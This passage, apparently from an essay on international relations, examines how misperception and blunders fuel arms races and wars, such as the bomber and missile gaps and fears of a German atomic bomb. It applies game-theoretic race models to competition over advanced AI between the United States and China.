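# Blunder rather than malice: how mistakes drive dangerous AI races between states

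## What it means for states to race or fight by mistake

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and American analysts inferred a fleet of up to 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they kept overestimating Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957. Meanwhile, the push to build more American bombers intensified, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts. President Eisenhower said in his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* (1961) that this "bomber gap" "was always a fiction", and he expected the "missile gap", a similar alarm about Soviet rockets, to prove fictional too.

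Scholars of international relations have collected many cases in which governments armed or fought because of a false belief or an internal failure. The same errors could arise in the competition over artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Other races and wars were intended, and distinguishing them from mistaken ones requires careful wording.

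### Blunder and malice

A blunder is a harmful decision that a state would not have taken if it had known the facts available in principle, or if its own organisations had worked as intended. Malice is deliberate aggression or a deliberate bid for dominance by a state whose view of the situation is broadly correct. If the United States had counted Soviet bombers correctly, it would presumably still have built some of its own, so the overcount explains only the extra bombers it built.

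This test applies to each government separately. The CIA notes that later accounts blamed the bomber gap on a deliberate Soviet deception, so the Soviet Union may have acted on purpose and the United States by mistake.

In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) asked whether the two world wars would still have happened if leaders' mistaken beliefs had been corrected. Before the Second World War, British and French appeasers misread Hitler, and Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Jervis argued that correcting these beliefs would not have prevented war, because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. Britain and France would simply have fought sooner. For the First World War, the answer depends on which belief is corrected. Germany would probably have gone to war even knowing that it would face Britain as well as France and Russia,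 but the leaders might well have held back had they known that the fighting would last four years. Calling a war a blunder therefore requires identifying the fact that leaders were missing, and it should be one that somebody could have known at the time. It is doubtful that the length of a future war meets that standard.

Making a mistake doesn't imply stupidity either. People can reason well from thin evidence and still reach a false belief, or reason poorly and happen to be right. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, judged Hitler correctly soon after the Nazis took power, but Jervis found no clear sign that he had reasoned better than the officials who disagreed with him. Defeat, or a high risk of it, is also weak evidence of a mistake. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army estimated a 50% chance of victory and its navy expected to lose half its forces.

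Harmful competition can occur without blunder or malice. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Charles Glaser (2004) distinguished arms build-ups that are a state's best available policy from those that are not. A government with a dangerous neighbour may arm for good reasons, understanding the risks and wanting no one's territory.

### Races and wars are different outcomes

The bomber gap fed an arms competition but did not lead to war. In Korea in 1950, Chinese and American armies fought without a prior arms race between their countries, after American officials misjudged what China would tolerate. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, treated arms races as one of several ways false beliefs can lead to war. Others are military overconfidence, failed appeasement and preemptive strikes, or attacks by a state that believes its rival is about to attack.

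The two outcomes also differ in pace. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research institute RAND, leaves arms races out of its analysis of escalation because most of them unfold over long periods, which give governments ample time for deliberate, centralised decisions. American intelligence analysts had time to correct their bomber estimates, which better methods and the first photographs from U-2 spy planes had brought close to reality by 1958, but a crisis rarely leaves time for such a correction.

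The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* raises a serious objection to the idea of war by mistake, pointing out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is strong evidence against the idea that wars start without anyone deciding to start them. It is weaker evidence against blunder as defined above, since a leader can knowingly authorise a war because of a false belief.

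### Where the errors come from

One source of these mistakes is poor information about capabilities. Soviet bases, factories and deployed weapons were almost invisible to outsiders in the 1950s, and the annual May Day parade was one of the few chances to see anything. Analysts therefore relied on reasoning about what Soviet leaders must want. An American estimate of March 1956, which the CIA has since published, rested on the judgment that those leaders would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The estimate was wrong partly because it misjudged their intentions. They never thought much of the Bison bomber, built fewer than 100, and had turned to missiles by the late 1950s.

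States can also race or fight because they misread each other's intentions. Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful assume that their rival knows it too. As American troops moved towards the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China intervened anyway, American leaders could explain it only by unremitting hostility. Threatening acts are also more dramatic than friendly ones. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West.

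Organisations can fail even when someone in the government has the facts. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to keep Britain out of the war. But he ordered the army to carry out its mobilisation plan, which depended on seizing the Belgian rail centre of Liège. Britain had a treaty commitment to defend Belgium. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, only the German army could have explained to him how the plan conflicted with his aim.

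### The security dilemma

Fear can drive states to compete even when nobody misreads anything. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, so the other responds in kind. John Herz (1950) named this pattern in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them worry about attack and gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

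In a spiral, each side takes the other's defensive reaction as proof of hostility and responds by going further. Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* uses the word more broadly, for any self-feeding conflict, including one in which a state knows its protective measures will threaten others. The difference matters in practice because better information may stop a spiral driven by misreading but may do little about a security dilemma. A rival that is peaceful today could change its aims later and would still have its weapons.

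### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds exist in people's minds, so one side can cross one without knowing it is there.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy. Even this choice involved a mistake, because the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany expected.

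Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its rival. The standard case is the US-led advance into North Korea in 1950. American officials considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the possibility. China had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians long believed that the advance towards the Yalu River, on China's border, had provoked the intervention. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas, which the advancing forces had crossed well before they came near the river.

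Escalation is accidental when a state's leaders did not intend the act itself, as when equipment fails, a crew hits the wrong target, or a unit acts without authority. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by accident. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities through the winter.

The remedies differ too. A threat may deter a deliberate step, but a government that does not know it is about to cross a line needs information. Preventing accidents takes safer equipment and clearer orders. These remedies can conflict. Measures to deter an attack may make accidents more likely, and reassurance meant to prevent a misunderstanding may persuade an aggressor that it can safely push further.

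### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

Whether a state should threaten or conciliate a rival depends on what the rival wants, and Jervis described two opposite ways of getting this wrong. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival instead becomes frightened and more aggressive, so the first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way. In the deterrence model, a state mistakenly makes a concession to an ambitious rival. The rival takes it for weakness and demands more, and when the state finally stands firm, the rival dismisses the warning as a bluff and goes too far.

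The two models therefore imply opposite policies. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, once said that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because it would need them if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. This reasoning overlooks the possibility that a peaceful but nervous Soviet Union would arm in response. The best-known example of the opposite mistake is from the 1930s, when British leaders attributed German hostility largely to a fear of encirclement.

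Rising tension is not enough to tell which model applies. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis thought that the exchange of threats mostly exposed an existing conflict, even though it looks like a spiral, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, which the United States was willing to fight to prevent.

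A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, suggests checking whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one, since a state that thinks its claims are just may not read a concession as weakness. It also suggests checking whether the concession would add to the rival's power, because the rival may enlarge its aims if it can take more. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, made a similar distinction with China and Russia in mind, writing that deterrence is the standard answer to a greedy state, while an insecure one poses a harder problem. Since governments can rarely be certain which kind of rival they face, Jervis advised them to combine firmness with reassurance and choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their diagnosis is wrong. He admitted that nobody had fully worked out how to do this.

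### Is the competition over AI an arms race?

States compete to have their companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They also compete for the advanced chips and large data centres that these models need. Their armed forces want AI for weapons, intelligence and planning.

Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a Chinese view of this contest in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The United States uses the phrase "winning the AI race" in its AI Action Plan, and it has tightened export controls and put Chinese firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in the name of national security. Xiao writes that China sees these measures as an attempt to contain Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. Xiao thinks the result has many features of a security dilemma.

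The American defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, had already preferred that term to "arms race". He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, above 10 per cent a year where 4 to 5 per cent is usual. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

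That figure is now out of date, but the point about general-purpose technology stands. "Race" is a fair word where each side hurries because of the other. "Arms race" fits only the military part, and only if military spending or forces grow unusually fast. Scharre still feared that automation would speed up combat beyond human control, and that talk of a race would encourage militaries to skip tests. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

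Four questions help to judge how exposed an AI rivalry is to error. The first is how well each side can see what the other is doing. AI systems are harder to count than ships or missiles, and even bombers proved hard to count. The second is how much time there is to check. American analysts had about three years to correct their bomber estimates, but the British retaliated for the bombs on London within a day. The third is whether a government can tell an accident from an attack. The damage in London would have looked the same whether or not anyone had ordered the bombing. The fourth is what a state gains by acting first. In 1914 the belief that striking first would bring a major advantage made war hard to avoid once the crisis had become severe.

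## How a mistaken belief can start a race

Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to check whether a false belief about a rival could have changed a state's decision.

### A game in which trust decides

Two states each choose whether to restrain their weapons programmes or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, and its rival has the same preferences.

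| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Racing alone brings an advantage, but it also costs money and adds danger, so its payoff is only 3. The worst outcome for either state is to hold back while the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

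Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is worth 4p points on average, because it earns nothing if the rival races, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is therefore better only when p > 2/3. A state that is 70% confident of its rival's restraint holds back, and one that is 60% confident races. The threshold is above one half because a state loses two points by wrongly trusting its rival (0 instead of 2) but only one by wrongly suspecting it (3 instead of 4).

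A state may race because it puts p, the probability that its rival will restrain, at only 0.6. If the rival was in fact going to restrain, the state loses a point at once and another when the rival sees what has happened and starts racing too. By then the low estimate of p has become correct, and each government can cite the other's programme to justify its own.

If racing while the rival restrains itself is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then yields 5 rather than 4 against a restrained rival and 2 rather than 0 against a racing one, so it is the better choice at every value of p. Both states would race even if each knew the other's intentions, and each would get 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both showed restraint.

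Correcting a state's false belief about its rival's plans can change its best choice in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. A state can also be wrong about the payoffs. A government that thinks racing alone is worth 5, when it is really worth 3, will race even if it trusts its rival not to. This mistake is easy to make with advanced AI because nobody has yet seen what the winner would gain.

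### How a build-up erodes trust

A state often estimates p by watching what its rival builds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how this can go wrong.

Suppose a state is 80% sure that its rival only seeks security and sees a 20% chance that it is aggressive. Assume for simplicity that a security seeker will hold back in the stag hunt and an aggressor will race. Then p equals the state's confidence that its rival only seeks security, and at p = 0.8 the state holds back.

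Then the rival builds up its forces. The state thinks a security seeker would do this with probability 0.4 and an aggressor with probability 0.9. The probability that the rival is a security seeker and builds up is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability that it is an aggressor and builds up is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The state's confidence that the rival is a security seeker therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64, just under two thirds, and the state races.

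The arithmetic is right, but one of the inputs is wrong. The state's own conduct had frightened the rival, and a frightened security seeker would have built up with probability 0.7. With that figure, the state's confidence would have fallen only to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.18), or about 0.76, and it would have held back. Even a small error is enough to start a race, since the state would have held back at any figure above 0.45.

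A government that does not know it frightens a rival underestimates the chance that the rival is arming for innocent reasons, so it treats the arming as stronger evidence of hostility than it is. Jervis saw this error in Acheson's view of China in 1950.

The simplification also makes the example too optimistic, because security seekers sometimes race out of fear. If one in eight did so, the chance of restraint would drop from 0.76 to about 0.66, and even the better-informed state would race.

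A spiral doesn't require bias, however. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Andrew Kydd (1997) built a model in which each state is unsure of its rival's aims and of how much the rival fears it. The states reason without bias, but build-ups still make them more suspicious. The same happens in the numerical example. Even with the correct figure of 0.7, confidence falls to 0.71 after a second build-up and to 0.65 after a third, if each counts as separate evidence. At that point the state starts to race, even though it has made no error of reasoning and its rival may want only security.

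Kydd also found that a security seeker can sometimes calm such fears by not building. Weak states, and states that racing and war would hurt badly, are especially likely to do this. Holding back must carry some risk to be reassuring, because an aggressor would do it too if it were safe.

In later work, Kydd defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In these models, spirals between two peaceful states are possible, but spirals in which one side is expansionist are far more likely. Kydd thought the Cold War began with an expansionist side. The models' fit with that history is weak evidence for them, since models of this kind can fit almost any behaviour given suitable starting beliefs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rising hostility must be a misunderstanding.

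### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

Two states in a stag hunt could presumably coordinate by talking if each knew that the other preferred mutual restraint. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, and that seems right in this case. But if a state is unsure what its rival prefers, the rival's promise of restraint is weak evidence. A state that has already decided to race would make the same promise, because in the table above it gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if it doesn't.

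Fearon's theory of war centres on why negotiation fails. War is costly, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two states can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The absence of a world government doesn't explain why they would miss such a wide range of bargains. Greed doesn't explain it either, since a greedy state would also want to save its $20.

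The first explanation is private information. If each state is certain that it would win, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Fearon argued that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds. If they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid war by sharing what they know, but each has an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to protect its war plans.

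Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese army put the odds at even. Its estimate was better informed, because Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. But Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake, since Russia had no reason to believe a boast and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined the plan. Still confident of victory, Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. If Russia would have compromised had it known the truth, its refusal was a blunder in the sense used here, even though Japan had good reasons to keep the truth secret.

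On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders gave such statements little weight. When warnings are discounted in this way, a government has to show its resolve through acts that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and those acts can bring war closer.

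Private information can also lead to war without anyone misjudging the odds. Fearon showed that a state unsure of its rival's willingness to fight will often do best to demand enough to run some risk of war. If war follows, the demand was still reasonable given what the state knew, though it would have chosen differently with the information its rival held.

### When the truth does not help

Fearon's second explanation is a commitment problem, in which the states know that a bargain would suit them both, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot.

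In the $100 example, suppose that whichever state attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. If the attacker's chance is only 65%, an attack is worth $45, and splits that give each state between $45 and $55 remain stable. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often rules out peace altogether. He thought it more often narrows the range of workable bargains, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

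Preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, come from the same difficulty. A rising state would like to secure peace now by promising to be moderate later, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia, whose army was growing. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to the promise. Fearon thought this made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war alone.

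Of Fearon's explanations for war, only private information involves states not knowing something about each other. In his commitment problems, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, so better intelligence or franker diplomacy would not solve them. Shared knowledge may even contribute to these problems, since a declining state attacks partly because both sides can see that power is shifting.

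*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to the approach of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every domain, and gives more weight to commitment problems. If that is right, much of the danger would remain even if rivals were well informed. But mistakes could still matter, because a government might attack or race to prevent a shift in power that was not going to happen.

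### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

A race can be more dangerous when the competitors can see each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found this in a model where several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

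A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 4, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster when no capabilities are known, about 8% when each team knows only its own, and about 23% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

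Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge under some assumptions. If enmity is milder (e = 0.5) and skill matters less compared with risk-taking (μ = 1), the risk is about 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. The warning about openness therefore applies mainly to bitter rivals, or to races in which skill matters a lot.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a contest between two states. Luck matters less as a parameter called decisiveness, m, increases. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10.

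Under public knowledge, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut safety to get ahead. The danger from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones only if decisiveness (m) is high. In the paper's plotted example, which has strong enmity, public knowledge is safer until m reaches about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. The value of openness about AI therefore depends partly on whether a small lead would settle the contest, which governments could also misjudge.

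Emery-Xu and colleagues think beliefs about decisiveness changed during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later carried out the first test even though some physicists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

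They also match one historical case to each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private knowledge. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed a close race, and the United States sped up its own programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such race. One case per combination can illustrate the model but cannot test it. The missile gap is also an awkward illustration, because American analysts had a false estimate. States in the model may lack information, but they know the true range of possibilities and never hold a false estimate.

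*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk* cites earlier work for the point that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a related model to suggest that the effect of falling behind depends on hostility. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the weaker one avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to predict what the weaker rival will do.

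Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that Fearon's bargaining theory fits these races, because a breakthrough could shift power so suddenly that there would be no shares to divide. Fearon had argued that states can make almost any prize divisible by adding payments or concessions on other issues. But commitment would again be the obstacle, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, could break a promise to share.

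### RAND's models of a race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for risks such as misuse or loss of control.

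The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the gain a country expects from accelerating while its rival does not, before counting the added risk. When c is larger than this gain, the game is a stag hunt.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. If c is 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. If c is 3, restraint is better for a country that is confident enough that its rival will also show restraint. The threshold is the gain divided by c, or 2/3, the same as in the first game above.

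The result therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. A government that estimates c at 1 when it is really 3 will accelerate even if it trusts its rival completely. Because its mistake is about the technology, intelligence on the other country would not correct it. Overrating A, the reward for coming first, could have the same effect.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their model: it assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks and benefits alike, so it cannot show what happens when they disagree. They also note that a country might do better by following than by leading, or that accidents caused by haste might slow the faster country down. Either would weaken the case for accelerating.

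In another version of the game, the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate, and AGI may arrive in any round. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, a country has more to lose from provoking its rival into permanent acceleration. Restraint can then last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both countries are better off in the meantime developing steadily than accelerating together. A mistaken belief that AGI is imminent could end that restraint.

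*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose sabotage, even if neither misreads the other. This result requires that a country gain more by sabotaging a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it. That might no longer be true if the victim could quickly identify the saboteur and retaliate severely, in which case mutual sabotage would no longer follow.

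Root finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can support restraint. Fearon's gunslinger example may explain the difference. A player can punish a betrayal only if it survives, and Root's extended models include "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. When Root adds risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, cooperation becomes possible again. As in the other RAND model, the countries would have to recognise those risks to act on them.

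## Arms races against threats that were exaggerated or absent

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article by Christian Ruhl and Haydn Belfield in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the United States twice raced against an opponent that was barely competing. The first race was to build the atomic bomb, which scientists urged on the government because they feared Germany would build one. The second was to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s. The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to classify as a mistake, because Soviet leaders may have been wrong about the United States but also knew they were breaking a treaty.

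### The German bomb

The scientists who first pressed for an American bomb had very little evidence about Germany. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped draft the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. In it, Einstein (1939) reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He suggested that Germany might have acted so early because the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research.

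These facts were equally consistent with a bomb project and a research programme, and Germany never had more than research. Still, Germany had excellent physicists, including the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg, and nobody wanted Hitler to be the only leader with an atomic bomb. According to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence, the Americans believed until 1944 that the German project was well ahead of their own.

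Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that Germany never began a bomb project. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out the essential physics of a uranium bomb in only a few days in spring 1940. Nobody in Germany wrote a comparable analysis, so German officials had no basis for committing large sums. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the authorities ordered a halt to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. The army then handed the uranium work back to the Reich Research Council.

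In June 1942 Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that an atomic bomb was out of reach and backed the V-2 rocket instead. That same month, Roosevelt approved full-scale production of an American bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. German wartime nuclear research cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate.

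The historian Mark Walker gives the German scientists more credit for effort, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Popp and colleagues think that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive project by about mid-1940. The early fear was therefore reasonable. Before 1942 Germany had made no final decision that American spies could have discovered, so it is hard to call the start of the American project a blunder.

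After 1942 there were clues that Germany had no crash programme to build a bomb. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and many of the authors were people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the journals for the first few years of the war and concluded that there was no crash programme. But a clever enemy might have published such papers to mislead. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American bomb laboratory, read a German paper that suggested German research was backward, and he warned that the ignorance in it might be feigned.

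Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) makes the stronger claim that British intelligence knew by the summer of 1942 that the German work was only experimental and did not tell Washington. If so, the American bomb project was partly the result of an organisational failure between allies. Its evidence is that heavy water, a material for reactor research, was going to two separate addresses in Germany. That suggests small-scale research but could not have ruled out a bomb project somewhere else.

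The Americans sent a scientific intelligence team, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out whether Germany was close to a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, two Italian physicists said they had done no atomic research for Germany and guessed that a German bomb would take at least a decade. By November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The capture of the German laboratories and scientists at the end of the war confirmed his conclusion.

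The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler and left on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Among those who did, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory of a private conversation, written down decades later, but it suggests that Groves would have wanted the bomb whatever Germany was doing.

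The government's purpose had been vague from the start. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who wrote the plan that Roosevelt approved in 1942, described the factories in great detail but wrote almost nothing about what the bomb was for. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for first use against Japan. Groves, however, implied to the Secretary of War in April 1945 that Japan had always been the target, a claim that the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research's *Always the Target* examines. Yet he later recalled, as Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reported, that Roosevelt had been "perfectly prepared" in December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany.

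There is little sign that anyone exaggerated the German threat for personal or institutional gain. But by the time Goudsmit reported, the project had thousands of workers, nearly finished factories and a second enemy to use the bomb on. Popp and colleagues think stopping was by then out of the question. Fear of Germany explains why the United States began so early and hurried so much, but not why the work continued for the last nine months, when American leaders knew the truth about the German threat.

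### How 500 bombers became 500 missiles

The bomber gap began with a miscount at an air display, but the forecast of hundreds of bombers also relied on assumptions about Soviet production and plans. The journalist Fred Kaplan explains them in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force analysts worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory that made the Bison bomber, partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts a day, that its workers would become more efficient and that the Soviet Union would open a second factory. They also reckoned that Soviet leaders would want about 500 bombers, because they would need that many to hit the important targets in the United States. In 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast of the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at up to 500 bombers within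 four or five years.

CIA economists led by Edward Proctor found the flaw in the forecast by reading the tail numbers in photographs of the bombers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, while the forecast assumed batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, and that batches of five would not fit what everyone knew about Soviet intentions.

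The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 ended the argument but did not settle what the Soviet Union wanted. Analysts dropped the high bomber forecast, and in November they predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, the Air Force had changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. A review in August 1958 upheld the forecast, according to a CIA paper (1959). The direct evidence at about that time was four to six long-range test flights, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

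The next forecasts were for missiles on launchers, ready to fire. In a once-classified CIA history that Bird and Bird include, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter compare these forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 1960, main estimate** | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
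| **February 1960, Air Force** | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| **June 1961, main estimate** | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| **June 1961, Air Force** | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| **June 1961, Army and Navy** | – | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| **Actual launchers** | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The main estimate of February 1960 for the following year was therefore at least 35 times too high. The Soviet Union did have a working ICBM, the SS-6, but it was a poor weapon that needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for better models. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and inferred that many launchers would follow.

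### Who wanted which number

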